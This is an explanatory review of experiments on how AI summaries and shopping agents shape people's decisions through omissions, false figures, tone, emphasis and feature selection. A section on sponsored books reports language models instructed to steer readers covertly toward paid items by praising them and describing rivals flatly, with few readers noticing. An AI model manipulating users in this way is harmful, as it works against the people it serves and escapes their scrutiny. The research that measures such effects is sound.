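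With neutral memory, 20% of plans were harmful or uninformed. In the other conditions, the figure ranged from 20% to 23%, and it was 20% in the condition where answers omitted the most. Only the memory of an anxious user who prefers short answers produced a statistically significant increase, to 23% (p = 0.04). Cahyono compared six conditions with neutral memory, so one result at that level could easily be chance. Combining the anxious user's memory with a request to keep it simple made omissions more common, but the share of harmful or uninformed plans was lower, at 21%.

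Averaged over the five models, the preference for short answers raised the share of answers missing a critical item from 8% to 28%. The share of harmful or uninformed plans rose from 20% to 22%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). Even if that increase is real, about nine in ten of the extra omissions did not change the verdict on the plan.

Cahyono's explanation is that the reader is a capable model that fills gaps with information it already has. The reader also became less confident when answers were only a few words long, and in 86% to 99% of cases its responses included a plan to check something first. By Kim and colleagues' definition, many of the items Cahyono lists would not be critical for this reader, because removing them did not change its decision.

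Small effects would also be hard to detect with this measure, because many plans failed for reasons other than omissions. With neutral memory, 20% of plans were harmful or uninformed, but only 8% of answers lacked a critical item. At least 12% of plans must therefore have failed even though the answer included every critical item, either because the reader ignored a warning or because the judge was too strict.

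### Whether people would fill the same gaps

This test probably understates the harm to people. The simulated reader, GPT-6 Luna, was also one of the five assistants, and with neutral memory it omitted a critical item in only 4% of its own answers, so it already had nearly all the information that the other assistants left out. A person who asks where to put a generator to keep it dry may not know that the exhaust can kill. The simulated reader also only states a plan, while people have to act during a power cut and don't always check first, even when they say they will.

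However, people have sources of information that the simulated reader lacked. A generator usually carries a warning about carbon monoxide, an insurer sends a policy document, and a friend may point out the mistake. A person might also ask a follow-up question after a four-word answer, which the test did not allow.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reader. Suppose that an extra share $m$ of answers lacks a critical item, that readers fill the gap with probability $k$, and that those who don't fill it go wrong with probability $h$. The increase in bad decisions is

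$$m(1-k)h$$

In the reader test, $m$ was 20 percentage points and the increase was about two points, so $(1-k)h$ was about 10%. If people filled half the gaps ($k = 0.5$) and went wrong in half of the remaining cases ($h = 0.5$), the increase would be five points. Nobody has measured $k$ or $h$ for human readers of these answers, and Cahyono calls the effect on people an open question.

The kind of fact matters at least as much as the kind of reader. Most of Cahyono's critical items are general knowledge, such as the danger of exhaust fumes, which a model may have learned in training. A reader can't work out from general knowledge that boot C comes in a wide fit, or that a certain shop cancels only whole orders. For facts like these, $k$ is close to zero unless the reader opens the product page or asks. The reader test is therefore weak evidence that omissions in shopping reports are harmless.

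A simulated reader can also miss something that any person would assume, as when the CoShop shopper doubted whether an item was a dress. Yet a language model may supply a safety rule that many people have never heard of. Researchers could remove part of this problem by testing with invented products, whose features readers can learn only from the report.

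## Experiments with people given false or incomplete information

Researchers compared decisions made from summaries with decisions made from full texts long before language models could write summaries. In May 1998, the US government's SUMMAC evaluation tested 16 summarisation programs on professional information analysts. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports how the summaries affected the analysts' speed and accuracy.

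### Decisions from summaries and from full texts

In one task, 21 analysts read a topic description and then a newspaper article, and decided whether the article was relevant. In another, 24 analysts sorted articles into five categories or "none of the above", using summaries the programs had written without knowing the topics. An article could appear in full (300 to 2,700 words), as a summary of up to 10% of its length, as a summary of whatever length the program chose, or as only its first 10%. Nobody told the analysts which version they had. A third task measured how many answers to set questions a summary contained, and involved no decision by the reader.

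The table gives the results for relevance, with the two kinds of error as shares of all decisions. The F-score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of accepted articles that were relevant and $R$ is the share of relevant articles that the analyst accepted.

| What the analyst read | Seconds per decision | Relevant but rejected | Irrelevant but accepted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59 | 26% | 8% | 0.67 |
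| Summary of any length | 33 | 28% | 8% | 0.64 |
| Summary of up to 10% | 20 | 35% | 7% | 0.53 |
| Opening 10% | 23 | 41% | 5% | 0.42 |

Summaries of any length cut the time by almost half, with no significant loss of accuracy. The experiment could have missed a modest loss, because each analyst saw only 20 of 1,000 articles in full, and the F-score had to fall by about 0.10 before the difference counted as significant. The shorter summaries did lower accuracy. Analysts accepted irrelevant articles about as often as before, but they rejected more of the relevant ones because the summaries lacked the passage that made the article relevant.

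On the sorting task, 10% summaries reduced the time from 43 seconds to 25. The F-score fell from 0.50 to 0.43, but this drop was again not significant. Longer summaries saved no time.

The full texts were an imperfect baseline. Analysts who had the full articles still rejected about four in ten of the relevant ones. When a group of analysts judged the same full articles for relevance, they agreed unanimously on only 17% of them. People may make many mistakes even with a complete report.

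Most of the programs tested in SUMMAC in 1998 copied passages from the article, and only two altered the wording, by shortening sentences or replacing pronouns. A copied sentence can mislead when it loses its context, but a program that only copies is unlikely to invent a product feature. A language model writes new sentences, so it can invent features as well as omit them. SUMMAC therefore provides evidence only about omissions. Its analysts also judged one article at a time, whereas a shopper compares several items.

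### Choosing a car with a tool that gets a figure wrong

The clearest experiment on false features is about cars. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to imagine that they ran a delivery service. In each of five rounds they chose between two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space for its length:

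$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{cargo space with the rear seats folded}}{\text{length of the car}}$$

Some participants had an ordinary search engine. The others had a tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that answered questions in plain language but could not hold a conversation or cite sources.

The last round always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded. For example, a hypothetical car 190 inches long might hold 90 cubic feet with the seats folded and 45 with them up. Its correct ratio of cargo space to length is 0.47, which beats a rival's 0.39, but the seats-up figure gives it a ratio of only 0.24.

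| Round | Right choice with search engine | Right choice with AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| First four, where the tool was reliable | 92% | 95% |
| Last, where the tool was often wrong | 93% | 47% |

In the last round, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 (47%) got a right answer and chose the right car. None of the 27 went back to check the answer they were given. Many of them had pasted the question into the tool, while people who put it in their own words more often got correct figures.

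These participants behaved like the boot buyer who simply trusts the agent. When people trust the tool this way, their accuracy falls below the search engine's 93% once the tool's error rate exceeds about 7%. That comparison leaves out time. An average choice took 1.6 minutes with the tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine.

Participants did not seem to realise anything had gone wrong. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable, and the AI group rated the overall experience 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search group. A shop that monitored its assistant through satisfaction scores would have missed the problem.

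Spatharioti and colleagues ran the experiment in spring 2023 on a model that could not look anything up, so the tool's error rate is out of date. They also chose the last round because they expected the model to fail on it. The 47% therefore doesn't show how often people using a 2026 assistant buy the wrong car. People might still respond to a wrong figure in the same way.

Even that result from Spatharioti and colleagues calls for some caution, because participants received a flat $4 however carefully they worked. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have thought the job was to repeat the tool's answer. A buyer spending $40,000 would presumably check more carefully. On the other hand, assistants that are usually right may give people less practice at checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people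 will stop fact-checking altogether.

A newer experiment suggests that paying people to be accurate doesn't solve the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were given six obscure questions about films, chosen because a language model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was likely to make up answers to them. Only some participants could consult the model, but all could decline to answer. Access to AI advice made people less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. For a shopper, declining corresponds to buying nothing, which is often the best response to a doubtful claim about an expensive product.

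People can spot false descriptions when they are looking for them and have the source in front of them. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-recording study, 27 people checked AI-written descriptions of images. They were right 86% of the time on errors about an object's attributes, such as its colour, and slightly but not significantly more often on errors about which objects were there or how they were related. The car buyers had no source beside the answer, and nobody had told them to look for mistakes.

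### Colour-coding the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to prompt people to check an AI tool's figures by colouring them. All 120 participants used the tool for three rounds of the same car task, and only the colouring differed between groups. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence figures on a red background and the rest on green, and a third saw only the red highlighting.

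The colours were based on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. A figure turned red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. The researchers could not get these probabilities from GPT-3.5, so they used the older GPT-3.

All three groups did well in the first two rounds. In the last, where the model's first answer was often wrong, the results were:

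| Colouring | Right choice in the last round |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

Both kinds of highlighting roughly doubled accuracy by prompting people to ask again. Among participants whose first question asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the groups shown colours asked a follow-up question in the last round. In the round before, when the answer was right, 5 of 24 did. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up in either round.

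The set-up favoured the highlighting, though. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the true measurements for every question except the first one in the last round, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. They had also made sure that the model had low confidence in the false figures. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong figure with high confidence, and the mistake would then appear in reassuring green. Even under these conditions, more than four in ten people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

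Highlighting also cannot mark a feature that is missing from the summary. An agent that leaves out a boot's width would need to add a separate line stating that the width was unavailable or omitted.

### False claims about medicines

The car buyers had to rely on the tool for their figures, but participants in *When Hallucinations Travel* read standardised information before they received an AI reply. They then made a choice about medication. The paper reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which the researchers varied how severe the false claims in the reply were.

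In the first study, more severe falsehoods changed how participants understood a relationship between risks. They also changed how participants weighed how soon a medicine starts working against how long it lasts.

That second effect is one that the boots model doesn't include. In the model, a false claim changes what the shopper believes about an item, but what she wants stays fixed. Suppose instead that she adds up her beliefs with weights:

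$$s(x)=\sum_f \beta_f\,v_f(x)$$

where $v_f(x)$ is how good she thinks item $x$ is on feature $f$, and $\beta_f$ is how much she cares. Take one medicine that works fast but wears off early, scoring 1 for onset and 0 for duration, and another with the scores reversed. A patient who gives onset a weight of 0.6 and duration 0.4 prefers the fast one. If a false story about how the drugs work moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, she switches, although she is still right about how fast each one works and how long it lasts. A fact-checker who quizzed her on the two medicines' onset and duration would find no error.

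Participants also became more confused about where claims had come from, especially when the AI reply had invented a causal mechanism. This confusion could make the falsehood hard to correct, because someone who thinks an invented claim came from the standard information will not drop it after learning that the AI was unreliable.

The second study recorded people talking through their decisions. When the falsehoods were more severe, people used more of the false material in their reasoning, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original evidence. They were also worse at reasoning about sources when they later recalled the exchange. The effects were more limited when people passed the information on or reflected on the decision afterwards.

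All of these effects are on reasoning and memory. The published abstract does not report any change in which medicine people chose, so the studies suggest how a false claim could plausibly lead to a bad decision but do not show that it did.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then talked with a chatbot. Misleading chatbots produced the most false memories and lowered people's confidence in what they remembered correctly. The material didn't matter to participants personally, and the researchers tested them immediately, so the effects could differ when people are making a real medical decision.

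### When people mark an item down for a gap

The best experiments on omissions are older and don't involve AI. Since the 1980s, marketing researchers have left features out of product descriptions to see how buyers respond. Their results bear on whether a reader treats an omitted feature as a mismatch, gives it half a point or ignores it, which the boots model left open.

Johnson and Levin (1985), in *More than Meets the Eye*, asked people to evaluate televisions described in varying detail. The more information was missing, the less favourable the evaluations were.

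Simmons and Lynch (1991), in *Inference Effects without Inference Making?*, found that people rated a product lower when they noticed that a feature was missing from its description. They gave people products described by a single feature, and changed the descriptions of competing brands so that different features seemed to be missing. When people noticed a gap, the feature they did know about also had less influence on them. Their recorded thoughts showed that they usually noted the gap without inferring a value, so the lower ratings usually didn't depend on a low guess at the missing value.

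An AI report that gives the width of every boot except the only wide one would create this situation, and a shopper who needs wide boots would penalize the one she should buy.

### When people fill the gap

People sometimes fill in a missing value themselves, particularly when they can infer it from another feature. In *Information integration in price-quality tradeoffs*, Levin, Johnson and Faraone asked people how satisfied they would expect to be with ground beef, given its price, its quality or both. When the quality was missing, some people seemed to infer it from the price, taking more expensive beef to be better. Others seemed to assign the same value whenever information was missing.

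The reason a reader lacks a fact may also matter. UCLA Anderson Review describes eight experiments by Daniel Walters and Hal Hershfield. When people had never known a feature, they tended to infer it from a related feature they did know. When they believed they had known it and forgotten, they relied on their overall opinion of the product. A shopper at the end of a long chat with an agent could easily believe she has forgotten a boot's width, and assume it was suitable because she likes the boot.

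People can become overconfident when they fill in missing information. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people who notice missing information often infer it, and that these inferences make them feel less uncertain and more confident.

How often people infer missing values is less clear. Simmons and Lynch found that people who noticed a missing value usually inferred nothing about it. In later studies of laptops, yoghurts and other choices, people explicitly mentioned an inference for only about 12% of missing values. That figure is probably too low, because people may infer more than they write down or say aloud, but it isn't evidence that readers routinely fill in what a report omits.

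### When the features that every option shares decide the choice

Those later studies are by Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, who tested about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum. They showed that gaps can change which option people choose, and in a predictable direction. One of their problems used three health clubs:

| | Club A | Club B | Club C |
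|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $230 | $420 | not given |
| Exercise machines | average | not given | very good |
| Driving time | not given | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

Each person chose between two of the clubs. Any two clubs both had values for only one feature, and most people chose the club that was better on that feature. When the shared feature was the fee, 66% chose A over B. When it was driving time, 65% chose B over C, and when it was machines, 70% chose C over A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking of the clubs could account for them.

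A group's choices can form a circle like that even when each person's preferences are consistent, as can happen in elections. Kivetz and Simonson therefore also asked some people to make all three choices. For laptops, 28% of 94 people made circular choices in the predicted direction, and only one person did so in the opposite direction. The rates for yoghurts and cordless phones were 14% and 12%, and again almost nobody made circular choices in the opposite direction.

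They also ran a test that comes close to replacing an incomplete report with a complete one. They took the three laptops and filled the blanks with values near the middle of the market's range. Different people chose from the complete descriptions:

| Choice | With gaps | With every value |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 36% |
| B over C | 64% | 30% |
| C over A | 79% | 38% |

Completing the descriptions reversed the majority in every pair. The size of the change reflects the values the researchers chose, which put each laptop that had been ahead on the shared feature behind on the other two. With different values, the change could have been smaller or in the opposite direction. The first group had no way of knowing what the missing values were.

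The laptop choices also indicate how people treat blanks. If people had filled each gap with an average value, they should have chosen as the second group did, but they chose the opposite. Their choices fit the boots model's harsher rule that a blank adds nothing to an option's score. Under that rule, the two laptops' blanks cancel out and the shared feature decides the choice. However, people would have chosen in much the same way if they had simply paid little attention to any feature that only one option had.

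People's explanations suggest that they treated missing values less consistently than either rule would. Kivetz and Simonson asked 115 museum visitors to write down reasons for their choices. The visitors held a missing value against an option in 20% of cases when that option was worse on the shared feature, and in 10% when it was better. They explicitly dismissed the missing value as unimportant in 1% of cases when the option was worse and 12% when it was better. One wrote of a club with no driving time listed, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." People often seem to have picked a favourite using the feature they could compare, and then decided how much the missing values mattered.

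Agents mostly write in sentences, where gaps are harder to see than in a table cell marked "Information Unavailable". But the circle was about as strong when the researchers described the laptops in sentences and didn't mention the missing values. People also found it slightly easier to choose the option that was ahead on the shared feature, rating the difficulty at 3.4 out of 10 instead of 4.1, so an easy decision doesn't mean the report was adequate.

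An agent can therefore steer a choice without saying anything false or flattering, by reporting some features for every item and others for only some items. If it gives a price for every boot but width for some and waterproofing for others, people will probably give price too much weight.

Warning readers about this may not help much. Kivetz and Simonson recount an earlier study by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people kept relying on the shared feature after warnings, feedback and even payment for weighing features equally. Having people rate each feature's importance before they saw the options worked better for laptops. The share choosing B over C fell from 64% to 43%, and the estimated rate of circular preferences fell from 31% to 20%, though that rate hardly changed for yoghurts. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also less affected. A buyer might protect herself a little by writing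 "wide fit, then price" before she opens the agent's report.

### When nobody notices the gap

In the experiments with laptops and health clubs, one option had a value that the other lacked, so an attentive reader could notice the gap. If an agent leaves out width for all five boots, the reader has no such difference to notice. Psychologists call the failure to notice missing information omission neglect. *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information* (Wright, Clarkson and Kardes, 2015) traces the idea to 1991 work by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues. People rely on what a description contains and neglect what it lacks, so they form biased judgements that are hard to change.

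Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people familiar with a type of product were more likely to notice when important information about it was missing. This is a problem for AI reports, because the people with the most reason to ask an agent about hiking boots are those who know least about them.

According to *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people are more likely to detect omissions when they are judging something near rather than distant, and when they are thinking concretely. For example, someone buying boots for a walk on Saturday may be more likely to notice missing information about fit than someone vaguely planning a trip for next year.

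People are also slow to suspect that information was left out on purpose. The economists' argument that buyers will assume the worst about a silent seller holds only if buyers notice the omission and draw that conclusion. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when marketers deliberately withheld information. Even those who noticed might not suspect that the seller had something to hide, unless the omission was strongly flagged. If an agent's omissions are accidental, this leniency does less harm than it would with a seller who hides bad news, but the buyer still lacks the fact.

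Readers who have their own source of information are in a much better position. Axios reports on a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI-written drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students already had their own notes and generally maintained their quality. A shopper who has only an agent's report has no similar information to check it against.

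These findings suggest that when an agent omits a feature for one item, readers may notice and rate that item lower, or excuse the omission if they already like the item. If the agent omits the feature for every item, most newcomers will probably choose as though the feature did not exist.

### Why a person can't simply choose twice

CoShop could rerun a choice because its simulated shopper doesn't remember the first one. People remember their choices, and an incomplete description can affect what they choose later, even once they have complete information.

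Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people make three choices in a row, all of yoghurts or all of laptops. Because values were missing from the first two sets, some people could compare the yoghurts only on taste, and others only on vitamins. The third set was complete and the same for everyone, with one yoghurt better on taste and the other on vitamins. The share of people who chose the yoghurt with the better taste was 26 percentage points higher in the group that had been able to compare taste earlier. For laptops the equivalent difference was 15 points. When another 200 people did ten minutes of unrelated tasks before the final choice, the difference was 23 points for yoghurts and 12 for laptops, though the one for laptops was no longer significant.

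Someone who chose boots from an agent's report and then chose again from complete descriptions would probably still be somewhat influenced by the report's priorities when making the second choice, which would make the complete descriptions look less useful than they are. Researchers could avoid this by giving the two versions to separate groups of people. SUMMAC took a similar approach by showing each analyst only one version of an article.

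No published experiment appears to have had people choose from an AI agent's report and then from complete descriptions of the same items.

Cost may be one reason. In CoShop, better reports could have corrected at most 4% of choices. Researchers would need about 2,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 56% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The first car experiment had 90 people in total. Testing only reports that omit something that ought to affect the choice would be far cheaper. If a line about width raised the share of wide-footed buyers who chose the wide boot from 20% to 50%, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect it.

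## Experiments with people on tone, emphasis and order

Biased emphasis can push a buyer towards one pair of boots even when every fact in the report is right. Since 2024, researchers have tested the effects of tone, emphasis and order on more than 4,000 people. Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a product or issue, or what they said they would buy, and only one asked people to choose something they expected to receive.

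### How often summaries change a review's tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues measured how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarize it. They gave six models 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a framing change when the two labels differed.

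They also measured primacy bias, which here means concentrating on the beginning of a text. They divided each original into thirds and used a program to score how close each third was in meaning to the summary. They counted a summary as biased if

$$s_{\text{beginning}}>s_{\text{middle}}+0.05$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, which can be at most 1. The researchers chose the 0.05 threshold as a rule of thumb.

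Across the six models and both kinds of text, an average of 26.42% of summaries changed the framing and 10.12% showed primacy bias. For product reviews alone, the averages were 22.4% and 11.8%. The figures for the first four models in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and those for the other two come from the researchers' replies to peer reviewers.

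| Model | Framing changed | Primacy bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 23.7% |

These results date from July to September 2025. All six models are far weaker than the ones behind commercial assistants in late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the newest of the six, changed the framing more often than three of the four older models and had the most primacy bias, so newer models don't necessarily do better on either measure.

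Some of the framing changes are probably errors by GPT-4o-mini. In a check on 500 reviews, its ratings matched the reviewers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it were wrong 8% of the time, and its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, it would report a change in about 15% of pairs even if every summary kept the original tone. Three of the six models had reported framing changes in about 15% of pairs. But an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so the errors are probably not independent and should account for fewer reported changes than this estimate.

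A summary can be good even when its sentiment label differs from the review's. In one published example, a reviewer likes the apps on a Samsung tablet but complains about the storage and battery, and is returning it. GPT-3.5's summary covers all of this. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper would learn much the same from both.

### Buying after reading a summary that is too positive

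Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects people. They had 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews, and say whether they would buy each product. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

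The gap between 52% and 84% is 32 percentage points, so people were about 60% more likely to buy, not "32% more likely" as the researchers write.

Neither figure applies to ordinary AI summaries, because the researchers deliberately chose summaries that strongly changed the tone. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say that each chosen summary had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Only about 4% of the product summaries by the four older models did this. Those models more often turned a positive review into a neutral summary. If 4% of summaries raise the share of willing buyers by 32 percentage points, the average effect across all summaries is about 1.3 points, and summaries that make a review less positive could cancel it out.

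The experiment also had no group that read accurate summaries. A summary is shorter and easier to read than a long review, so some of the increase could be due to length. One peer reviewer objected that the paper didn't compare the AI summaries with summaries written by people. Alessa and colleagues replied that people can't write summaries on the scale that shops need, so what matters is whether the AI's biases are acceptable. That is a fair point about whether to use AI summaries, but it doesn't show how much of the 32-point gap came from tone.

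The price people were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%. A positive summary may therefore persuade many undecided people without making them value the product much more.

The 60% hallucination rate often quoted from the same study comes from a separate test about political news. The models had to judge whether news items from after their training data ended were true, so the figure doesn't measure how often a summary invents a product feature. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, for example, incorrectly reports that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products.

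### Attempts to correct the summaries

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for the news test. Some were instructions to the model, such as to preserve the original sentiment. Others had the model summarize each part of the review separately, changed the order of the text, or adjusted how the model picked its next word.

The remedies had mostly discouraging results on the three models tested. For product reviews, the best remedy for Phi-3-mini lowered the rate of framing changes from 34.5% to 22.5%. The best one for Llama-3-8B lowered it from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B, all 15 remedies raised the rate, from 14.9% to between 18.9% and 26.6%.

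Only one of the 45 combinations of model and remedy reduced primacy bias in summaries of reviews. Reducing either framing bias or primacy bias often made the other worse. For example, the remedy that worked best on Llama-3-8B's framing made the model less likely to use negative words but raised its primacy bias from 7.0% to 18.4%.

In the news test, asking models to state their confidence helped the two weaker ones. The share of pairs in which Phi-3-mini correctly judged both a true item and its negated version rose from 8% to 29%. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 15% to 23%, but Llama-3-8B fell from 21% to 19%.

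### When the summary comes before the reviews

Wang and colleagues tested both positive and negative summaries, and varied whether people read them before or after customer reviews. In their experiment, published in September 2026, 278 people imagined buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read Amazon's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each of these three stages, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

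The researchers started from Amazon's real AI summaries and reversed the judgements to make a positive and a negative version of each. In the camera's positive summary the autofocus is fast, and in the negative one it is slow. The two versions cover the same features in almost the same sentences.

The researchers measured a summary's influence by subtracting each person's rating before the summary from the rating after it, and reversing the sign for negative summaries. A positive number means the person moved in the summary's direction. The average was 0.64 points for attitude and 0.61 for likelihood of buying. The table shows their regression's predictions for the attitude of someone with an average earlier rating.

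| | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 1.48 points | 0.30 points |
| Summary after reviews | 0.62 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones, especially when people read them first. Some of the difference may come from the scale. If the product description had already made people fairly positive, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

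Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people tended to side with the reviews. In those cases, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, but only 23% did after they read the reviews. A misleading summary at the top of a product page may therefore do less harm to shoppers who go on to read the reviews than to those who stop at the summary.

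Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their rating more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. This is only weak evidence that people don't notice the influence, because helpfulness is different from the size of a rating change. Someone might change their rating a lot after a summary because they read it first, and still reasonably find the detailed reviews more helpful.

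The reversed summaries changed the reported facts as well as the tone, so the experiment does not show the effect of tone alone. A sensible buyer should rate a camera lower after reading that customers found its autofocus slow. To isolate tone, researchers would have to keep the facts and change only the wording. The reversed summaries were also blunter than real ones, which usually mix praise with complaints.

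### AI summaries above search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasized either benefits or harms.

The table compares people who saw a summary with those who didn't. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers varied.

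| What people reported | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.25 means the average person who saw the summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who didn't. But small effects can matter when billions of people see such summaries.

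The summaries of harms seem to have influenced intentions and policy support more, which would fit Wang and colleagues' result. But Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasive effect when they compared the two kinds of summary directly.

Placement mattered less than it did in Wang and colleagues' work. Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top of the page changed attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. Moving a summary of benefits in the same way changed them by a further 0.10, which was not significant. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. One possible reason is that people can read a search page in any order, whereas Wang and colleagues controlled what participants saw first and asked for a rating before showing them anything else.

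Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI. If the same holds for shopping, an agent will most influence the buyers who know least about boots.

Xu and colleagues measured participants' attitudes and intentions immediately after they saw the page. Participants did not have to choose between options or act on what they had read.

### Steering readers towards a sponsored book

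The strongest evidence on biased emphasis comes from an experiment with real products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored" without telling participants.

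Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The rest talked with one of five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which showed books in a row with the sponsored one first. The model either described the books neutrally or tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored one. In one version of the persuasive chat, participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

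Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
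| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had picked at random, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book. Compared with that, putting the sponsored book first in the chat had only a small effect, while persuasive descriptions roughly tripled the share of people who chose one. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not significant. The five models had similar effects.

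In the ordinary persuasive chat, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, though most of those who did could identify the sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to detect but also less effective, because the models toned down their usual techniques.

Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations to identify those techniques. In the ordinary persuasive chat, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. They almost always praised it in superlatives or emotional language, and often explained why it suited that reader. They described other books flatly or with caveats. Clearly false claims were rare, and were only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books.

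Caveats and flat descriptions of the rivals were better predictors than praise of whether a reader chose the sponsored option. They may not have caused the choice, because the models chose their techniques in response to each reader, and praise was so common that the analysis could hardly detect its effect. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should check what an agent writes about the options it doesn't recommend. A flat description of boot B may omit the one feature that would have made the buyer choose it.

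An earlier experiment produced a similar effect with an assistant instructed not to lie. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with OpenAI's GPT-4 before making a hypothetical purchase. They varied which product GPT-4 favoured, and estimated that about 36% of people would have switched products if it had favoured the other one.

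In that experiment 61% of people noticed the steering, perhaps because there were only two products. The steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it. This result and the weak effect of labels in the book experiment suggest that telling people about a bias gives them only limited protection against it.

### How a tool makes some features seem more important

An agent can also influence a choice through the features it selects for comparison. Recommendation software did this long before language models. In a shopping experiment, the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray varied which features an electronic recommendation tool included. All else equal, a feature had more influence on people's purchases when the tool included it. They called this the inclusion effect.

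If an agent asks the boot buyer how deep she wants the lugs and compares all five pairs on lug depth, she may start to care about it, even if she had never thought about it and it hardly matters on the paths she walks. Her beliefs about the boots stay accurate, but the weight on lug depth in the weighted sum of features goes up.

The effect can be useful. A new hiker who learns from an agent that boots come in different widths should give width more weight. CoShop's simulated shoppers discover many of their preferences this way. The effect is harmful when the agent gives space to a feature that matters little to the buyer, or that favours the product it is promoting.

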